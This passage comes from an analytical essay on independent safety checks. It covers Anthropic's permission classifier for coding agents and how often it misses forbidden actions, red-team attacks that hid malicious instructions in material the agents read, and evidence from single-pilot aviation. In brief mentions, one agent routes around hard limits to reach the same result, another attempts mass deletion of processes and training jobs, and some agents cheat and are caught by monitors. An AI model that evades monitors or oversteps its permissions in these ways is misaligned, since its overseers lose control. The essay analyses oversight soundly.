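Some machines are not trained, so they have no training data in common with a learned model. A compiler follows written rules, and a relief valve responds to physical pressure. Ghanem argues that tools with fixed rules do not share a learned model's blind spots for the faults they cover. Their value as an independent check therefore depends on which faults they cover.

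A *type checker* rejects a program that puts one kind of data where another belongs, such as a name where it needs a number. Related tools check for other mechanical slips. Two bugs from the 1986 experiment show the limits of these tools. One programmer forgot to give a function a value along one path, and the program failed 607 times. None of the compilers that Knight and Leveson used checked for this mistake, though many now do. In the other bug, y[i] was typed where the calculation needed y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. A type checker would accept y[i] because it and y[j] are both numbers.

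A *proof checker* can cover much more, because it checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so it does not matter whether a careless student or a dishonest AI wrote it. For the interceptor program, the specification could state that a function returns "true" exactly when some circle of the given size covers all three points. No program with the geometry mistake could pass. But if the specification had described the circle through the three points, the checker would have accepted that mistake in every version.

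Specifications do contain such faults. Ron and colleagues found that the interceptor document allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which gave different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson describe a partial remedy from an earlier project, whose members wrote two formal specifications separately and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the program. The comparison exposes disagreements but misses any case that both specifications omit. When the two disagree, someone with authority over the system must still decide which is right. Another project had specifications in three languages, but one person wrote them all, and Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only".

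A simple consistency check can even catch some errors that two models share, without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

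Hard limits, such as the bounds of Ghanem's action envelopes, work without examining the controller's reasoning. But a limit stops only the actions it covers, and an agent may look for another way to the same result, as Brandwine's agent did.

Separate sensors provide independent information rather than an independent opinion about the same information. A person and a model who read the same broken gauge will both be wrong. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's own braking radar could have provided independent information if Uber had left the system on. Three copies of one sensor are a weaker safeguard because one cause can make them all fail, as ice did on Flight 447. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A second sensor therefore helps most when it works on a different physical principle.

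### Four checks on the same agent

Ghanem lists six things a controller and its check may share: training data, the model's ancestry, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and usually part of the ancestry. The new model has probably still learned from much of the same public text, and it may read the same files through the same tools.

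| Check | What it shares with an AI controller | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family | Training data, ancestry, vendor, often tools | Slips and visible rule-breaking, such as the cheats in Vaid's experiment | Mistakes that come from the shared model |
| Model from another vendor | Much of the public training data, often tools and specification | Some mistakes peculiar to the first family | Problems that are hard for every model |
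| Deterministic tool | The specification and the input data | Violations of the properties it covers, if the tool itself is sound | Everything else, including a wrong specification |
| Person | A sense of what is difficult, and the agent's reasoning if she reads it first | Facts that never reached the system, and rules that permit something harmful | Rare errors in long or repetitive work |

None of the four checks in the table makes the others unnecessary, but they differ greatly in the resources they need. A deterministic tool needs so little that it can run on every command, so it should take over checking any property that somebody can state exactly. A second model suits properties that are hard to state but easy to recognise. A person's attention is the scarcest of the four, and is wasted on anything the tool or the second model would catch.

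The developer whose agent is about to discard her unsaved changes could use all of them. A second model, from either vendor, can identify the command as destructive. A fixed rule can do better by saving a copy of the changes before any such command runs, without having to judge whether the agent is right. Neither can determine whether she still wants the afternoon's work unless she has written that down somewhere, but the saved copy lets her decide the next morning.

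## What reliability figures leave out

A reliability figure counts an error that loses an afternoon's work the same as one that bankrupts a company. If an agent runs a destructive command, a saved copy of the developer's work makes the error much less harmful, but the agent's error rate is the same with or without the copy. The figure also depends on how many cases were tested, what kind they were and what counted as a failure. A controller with the better figure can therefore still be the worse choice. Simple arithmetic is often enough to work out how much each omission matters.

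### Six catches against eight hundred

In the permission-prompt study, replacing the testers with the classifier would have gained 800 catches and lost six. Let G be the average harm that a gained catch prevents, and L the average harm that a lost one would have prevented. Replacement pays if

800 × G > 6 × L, or equivalently L ÷ G < 133

The testers would have been the better check only if the six commands that only they stopped were, on average, more than 133 times as harmful as the 800 that only the classifier stopped. Six is such a small count that chance could easily have made it two or thirteen, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 60 to 400.

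The harm that computer commands can do varies by more than a ratio of 133. When Anthropic graded real sessions for severity, its scale ran from 0, for a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for an action such as leaking a company's entire source code. Suppose an ordinary bad command wastes $200 of a developer's time. Preventing 800 of them saves $160,000, which is less than the cost of a single $1 million leak.

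No evidence suggests, however, that the six actions the testers caught were the most harmful ones. Someone who approves a command without reading it doesn't know whether it would be catastrophic. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, serious harm that the user had not requested was less common in auto mode at every severity level the company tested. The classifier has also stopped some very damaging actions. Inside Anthropic, it flagged an agent's attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

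The severity of some errors is a good reason to grade errors by harm and to set fixed limits on the worst ones. Anthropic has done some of this by designing the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Severity is a weaker reason to have a person read every prompt, unless that person is better than the classifier at catching severe errors.

### Three divided by n

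The worst outcomes are usually rare, so a test may not include a single one. Suppose a system gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system runs n trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Such rare failures matter because automated systems make so many decisions. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service whose agents run ten million commands a day would have about ten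 failures every day.

The rule of three also holds only if the trials are independent, which they often are not. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. For each model, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%. That limit would not apply to an attacker who learns from each failure and invents a new scenario.

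Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software, for which the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them. One of the papers, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a figure. Engineers could not establish it by combining several less reliable programs either, because calculating the combined reliability assumes that the programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that assumption.

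Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an engineer starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s)

If the only evidence is 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An engineer who understands the design may have good reasons to be more optimistic, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the test.

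*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, a distance that would involve roughly 96 deaths at the human rate.

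Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles have almost reached the first of those figures. That is enough to estimate the rate of injury crashes well. Its cars have been in about 180, or 0.67 per million miles, which is far below the human rate of 3.77 and accurate to within about 15%. The death rate is much harder to estimate from the same distance. At the national rate, about three people would have died. If the cars were involved in deaths at a fifth of that rate, the expected number would be 0.6, and at four-fifths it would be 2.4, so a single death would be unsurprising in either case.

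Deaths and serious injuries come from the same kinds of collision, so a large fall in serious injuries is a sound reason to expect fewer deaths. Waiting for billions of miles of proof would also mean more deaths if Waymo's cars are safer. This reasoning applies to ordinary collisions but not to a failure that has never happened, such as a faulty update that disables the brakes. Waymo also changes its software, so miles driven on older versions are evidence about today's cars only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old ones.

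### A thousand machines

In a fleet of 1,000 machines, each machine might fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails on a typical day. If all the machines fail together from a shared cause, the whole fleet stops about once every 1,000 days, with no failures in between.

| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reliability of each machine | 99.9% | 99.9% |
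| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Share of days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | 5 or 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of machines that fail on the same day. If each failure makes one passenger late, the two fleets do the same average harm. If the machines are a city's ambulances, the service can cover for one or five of them, but not for all. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, it averages about 2 units a day for the fleet whose machines fail independently and 1,000 for the fleet whose machines fail together. Testing a single machine would not show which fleet it came from.

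Simultaneous failure also makes a fleet look more reliable in trials than it is. Over 100 days, the fleet whose machines fail independently would have about 100 failures, while the fleet whose machines fail together would have a 90% chance of none. After 100,000 machine-days without a failure, an inspector might apply the rule of three and conclude that each machine fails less than once in 33,000 days, when the true rate is one in 1,000. Because the machines fail together, the inspector has seen only 100 separate trials, which support an upper limit on the daily failure rate of no better than 3%.

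Failures in real fleets are only partly linked. Cars that run the same program still meet different traffic, so most of their failures will happen separately. They will all stop together only if something affects them all, such as a bad update or a lost network connection. Different AI models often fail on the same questions, so building a fleet of AI agents from several suppliers' models gives less protection than it seems to.

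Operators can reduce the danger by installing an update on ten machines before the other 990, and by keeping some of the fleet on an older version. Identical software also has a large advantage after a failure, since engineers can repair a fault in every machine overnight, whereas drivers learn very little from one another's crashes. But a staged update doesn't protect against a fault that stays dormant in every machine until a particular date or an unusual storm triggers it, only against faults that show up quickly.

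### One classifier, many miss rates

Measured reliability also depends on the test. Anthropic first reported that the classifier in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That was only nine actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside. A later version missed 11% of the commands in the permission-prompt study. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the system it was protecting.

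*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported far worse results from an outside test. The test used 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about its limits, such as cancelling an old job or deleting stale files. A fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch, based on details such as who owned them. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that broke the rule, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Some of those 142 actions never reached the classifier, which missed 70% of the ones it did evaluate. The classifier also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it evaluated, compared with 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test on employees' sessions.

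In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of its agent's 24 forbidden actions. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

| Test | Actions that should have been blocked | Missed |
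|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, real actions beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, permission-prompt study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after changes | Not published | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 142 | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same requests, newer version | 24 | 54%, then 42% and 67% on repeats |
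| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with the limits stated | 24 | 8% |

These figures are compatible. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and they describe their test as a different workload from Anthropic's. The classifier's miss rate for a given user depends on her mix of cases. If 5% of her agent's dangerous actions resemble those in Ji and colleagues' test and the rest resemble those in the permission-prompt study, the classifier will miss about 15% of them. If the split is even, it will miss 46%.

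The last row of the table accounts for much of the difference. Across the three agents that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no check could have applied them. Without the rules, Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of forbidden actions and 37% of permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When a sentence in the request stated the limits, the classifier missed two of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 2% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action.

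Anthropic had similarly found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to it. The high miss rates therefore partly measure how much of the specification the user had left unstated. The developer at the prompt has this missing information and the machine does not, but she can supply much of it by writing one more sentence before the agent starts. However, the researchers took their sentences from the test's answer key, and a real user will sometimes forget a limit or get it wrong.

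A low miss rate can also mislead. Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's classifier, and the misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had refused all 197 requests for a considered judgment, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With this model, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions from other tasks, up from 23.

### Failures that pilots absorb

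Accident records contain pilots' errors but leave out most of the equipment failures that pilots recovered from, because investigators usually do not write a report when a pilot lands a faulty aircraft safely.

Suppose an airline industry has ten accidents in ten million flights, eight from pilot error and two from equipment failures that the pilots could not handle. On that record, removing pilots looks as if it would prevent eight accidents out of ten. But the two equipment accidents are what was left after the recoveries. If pilots recover from a share r of the failures that would otherwise cause an accident, the number of such failures is

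unrecovered failures ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose a fleet has ten accidents, eight caused by pilot error and two by technical failures that the pilots didn't recover from. If pilots recover from 99% of technical failures, there were 200 failures, and the same aircraft without pilots would have had 200 accidents. If pilots recover from half, there were four failures, and removing the pilots would have cut the accidents from ten to four. At a recovery rate of 80%, there would have been ten accidents with or without pilots. The accident record is the same in every case, so it can't show whether the pilots made flying safer.

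In its 2013 report on flight-deck automation, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a joint working group of American regulators and the aviation industry concluded that pilots frequently reduce safety risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA later tried to quantify this in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They combined worldwide accident figures for 2007 to 2016 with an estimate that pilots deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. They calculated that pilots managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for each accident to which pilot error contributed.

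That ratio shows how much work accident statistics leave out, but it doesn't show how many malfunctions would have ended in an accident without a pilot, which would be the useful number. Most malfunctions are minor, and an aircraft would survive many of them if nobody did anything. Pilots deal with others by following a checklist that software could follow too.

The evidence is more direct for pilots who take over when another pilot becomes incapacitated. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (single-pilot operations), cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot.

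This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot. The on-demand aircraft were generally smaller and may have had simpler autopilots. A lone pilot who fell ill but still landed might never appear in an accident database. Even so, 51 recoveries without a loss are hard to explain unless the second pilot helped.

Milder trouble is far more common, and official figures barely record it. The same report cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. In a survey with 6,300 responses from European pilots, crew members reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a rate more than 40,000 times as high. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion. Pilots who had noticed an incapacitation may also have been more likely to reply. Even so, accident statistics do not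 count the cases in which a colleague notices a tired pilot in time.

### Flying the cruise with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers want regulators to let one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines need fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Dutch and German aerospace research centres did most of the work. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, brought the findings together. ("eMCO", for extended minimum-crew operations, is the industry's name for the plan.)

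The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared how two pilots and one pilot alone would handle about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fire. For each situation, they asked what the second pilot contributes and whether anything would replace that contribution. They did not try to predict an accident rate.

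*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany. Five crews arrived at three in the morning. In each crew, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit while the captain flew alone. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same emergency 37 minutes after a full rest period had ended.

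The crews with a newly woken pilot completed the emergency actions as quickly as the others. In one of them, the first officer did not feel fit to act, and the captain managed alone with more effort. The captains were more tired and bored while flying alone than before or after, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers had wanted ten crews, each tested under both conditions, but had trouble recruiting. If three crews out of three handle an emergency well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 63%.

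*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the second experiment, held in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. One scenario involved a passenger who became steadily more ill, and the other a double hydraulic failure. The resting pilot did not sleep this time. He or she waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and a researcher led them back to the cockpit about two minutes after the flying pilot called for help. For 15 minutes after the call, the returning pilot was not allowed to act or take part in decisions, to allow for the grogginess that follows sleep.

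Most crews found that rule hard to follow. The final report describes it as unrealistic to expect a captain to sit idle during an emergency, although earlier research suggests that grogginess can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. People are also poor judges of when they have recovered.

The first serious gap was cross-checking. During the medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots found the error only after the other one returned and they worked through the decision together. Almost all the participants worried about flying without someone to check their work. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as a calculation, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that could check every decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check the remaining decisions herself, with the same tiredness and mistaken belief that produced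 the error.

The researchers also looked for a machine that could detect a pilot's collapse as well as a colleague does. In a 1971 simulation, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. They can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd instruction, and can then ask a question. No single instrument could detect every kind of impairment. Software that checks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

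Some of the other problems were mundane. The planned periods in which one pilot flies while the other sleeps last two to two and a half hours, and a healthy pilot goes a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

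Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from showing that the plan is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. EASA also notes that the study took the current cockpit as its reference. The verdict depended on the burden of proof, which fell on the plan's supporters. Because the plan would remove an existing check, they had to show what would do the same job.

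EASA now intends to develop the new technology for cockpits that still have two pilots, and to consider other arrangements only after collecting data from normal flights. Those data should fill some of the gaps in the accident record. If a monitoring system and a second pilot both monitor the same pilot for several years, an airline can count how often each detects something the other misses, without any passenger depending on the machine alone.

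Flying an entire trip with one pilot would be harder still. The aircraft would have to detect a pilot's collapse during take-off or landing almost instantly, then choose an airport and land by itself. The companion report on single-pilot operations points out that such an aircraft could fly autonomously. The pilot would then be useful only for decisions in unforeseen situations, and would have to make them after hours of watching a system that seldom needed intervention, a job Bainbridge thought people did badly.

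### The same omissions in human records

Not every gap in the machine's record is a reason to keep a human in the loop, because the human record has the same gaps. The second pilot's 51 recoveries out of 51 are compatible, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of about 6%. The testers' catch rate also comes from a single test. Nobody has given the vague requests from Ji and colleagues' study to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would do better on them than the classifier did.

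Human failures can be dependent too. Two pilots on the same night flight are tired at the same hour, and many respondents to the European survey said they had fallen asleep in flight or seen a colleague do so. Operators who are all trained from one manual may also learn the same mistaken belief. Such failures won't usually affect a thousand people on the same day, but they make a second person less useful than her individual record suggests.

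Machines also catch errors that go uncounted. When a collision warning prompts a pilot to correct a mistake, or a classifier blocks a command that a developer would have approved, there may be no accident to investigate. The eight pilot-error accidents in the earlier example were likewise those that remained after automatic systems had caught some of the pilots' errors. A fair estimate of what either humans or machines contribute has to include the other's errors that they kept from causing accidents.

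An unmeasured benefit may also turn out to be zero or close to it. In the permission-prompt study, for example, the number of dangerous commands that developers caught and no classifier would have recognised was six out of 1,053. The number might be higher for developers working on their own projects, but that is a reason to measure it there, not to assume it is large.

One way to measure how often people prevent accidents is to record each human intervention, then rerun the case in a simulator without it. If 300 reruns all end safely, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 1% of interventions of that kind prevent an accident. If three end in a crash, the interventions prevented three accidents that no accident record would show. The simulator has to reproduce the real failure accurately, and it can't rerun emergencies that haven't happened yet.
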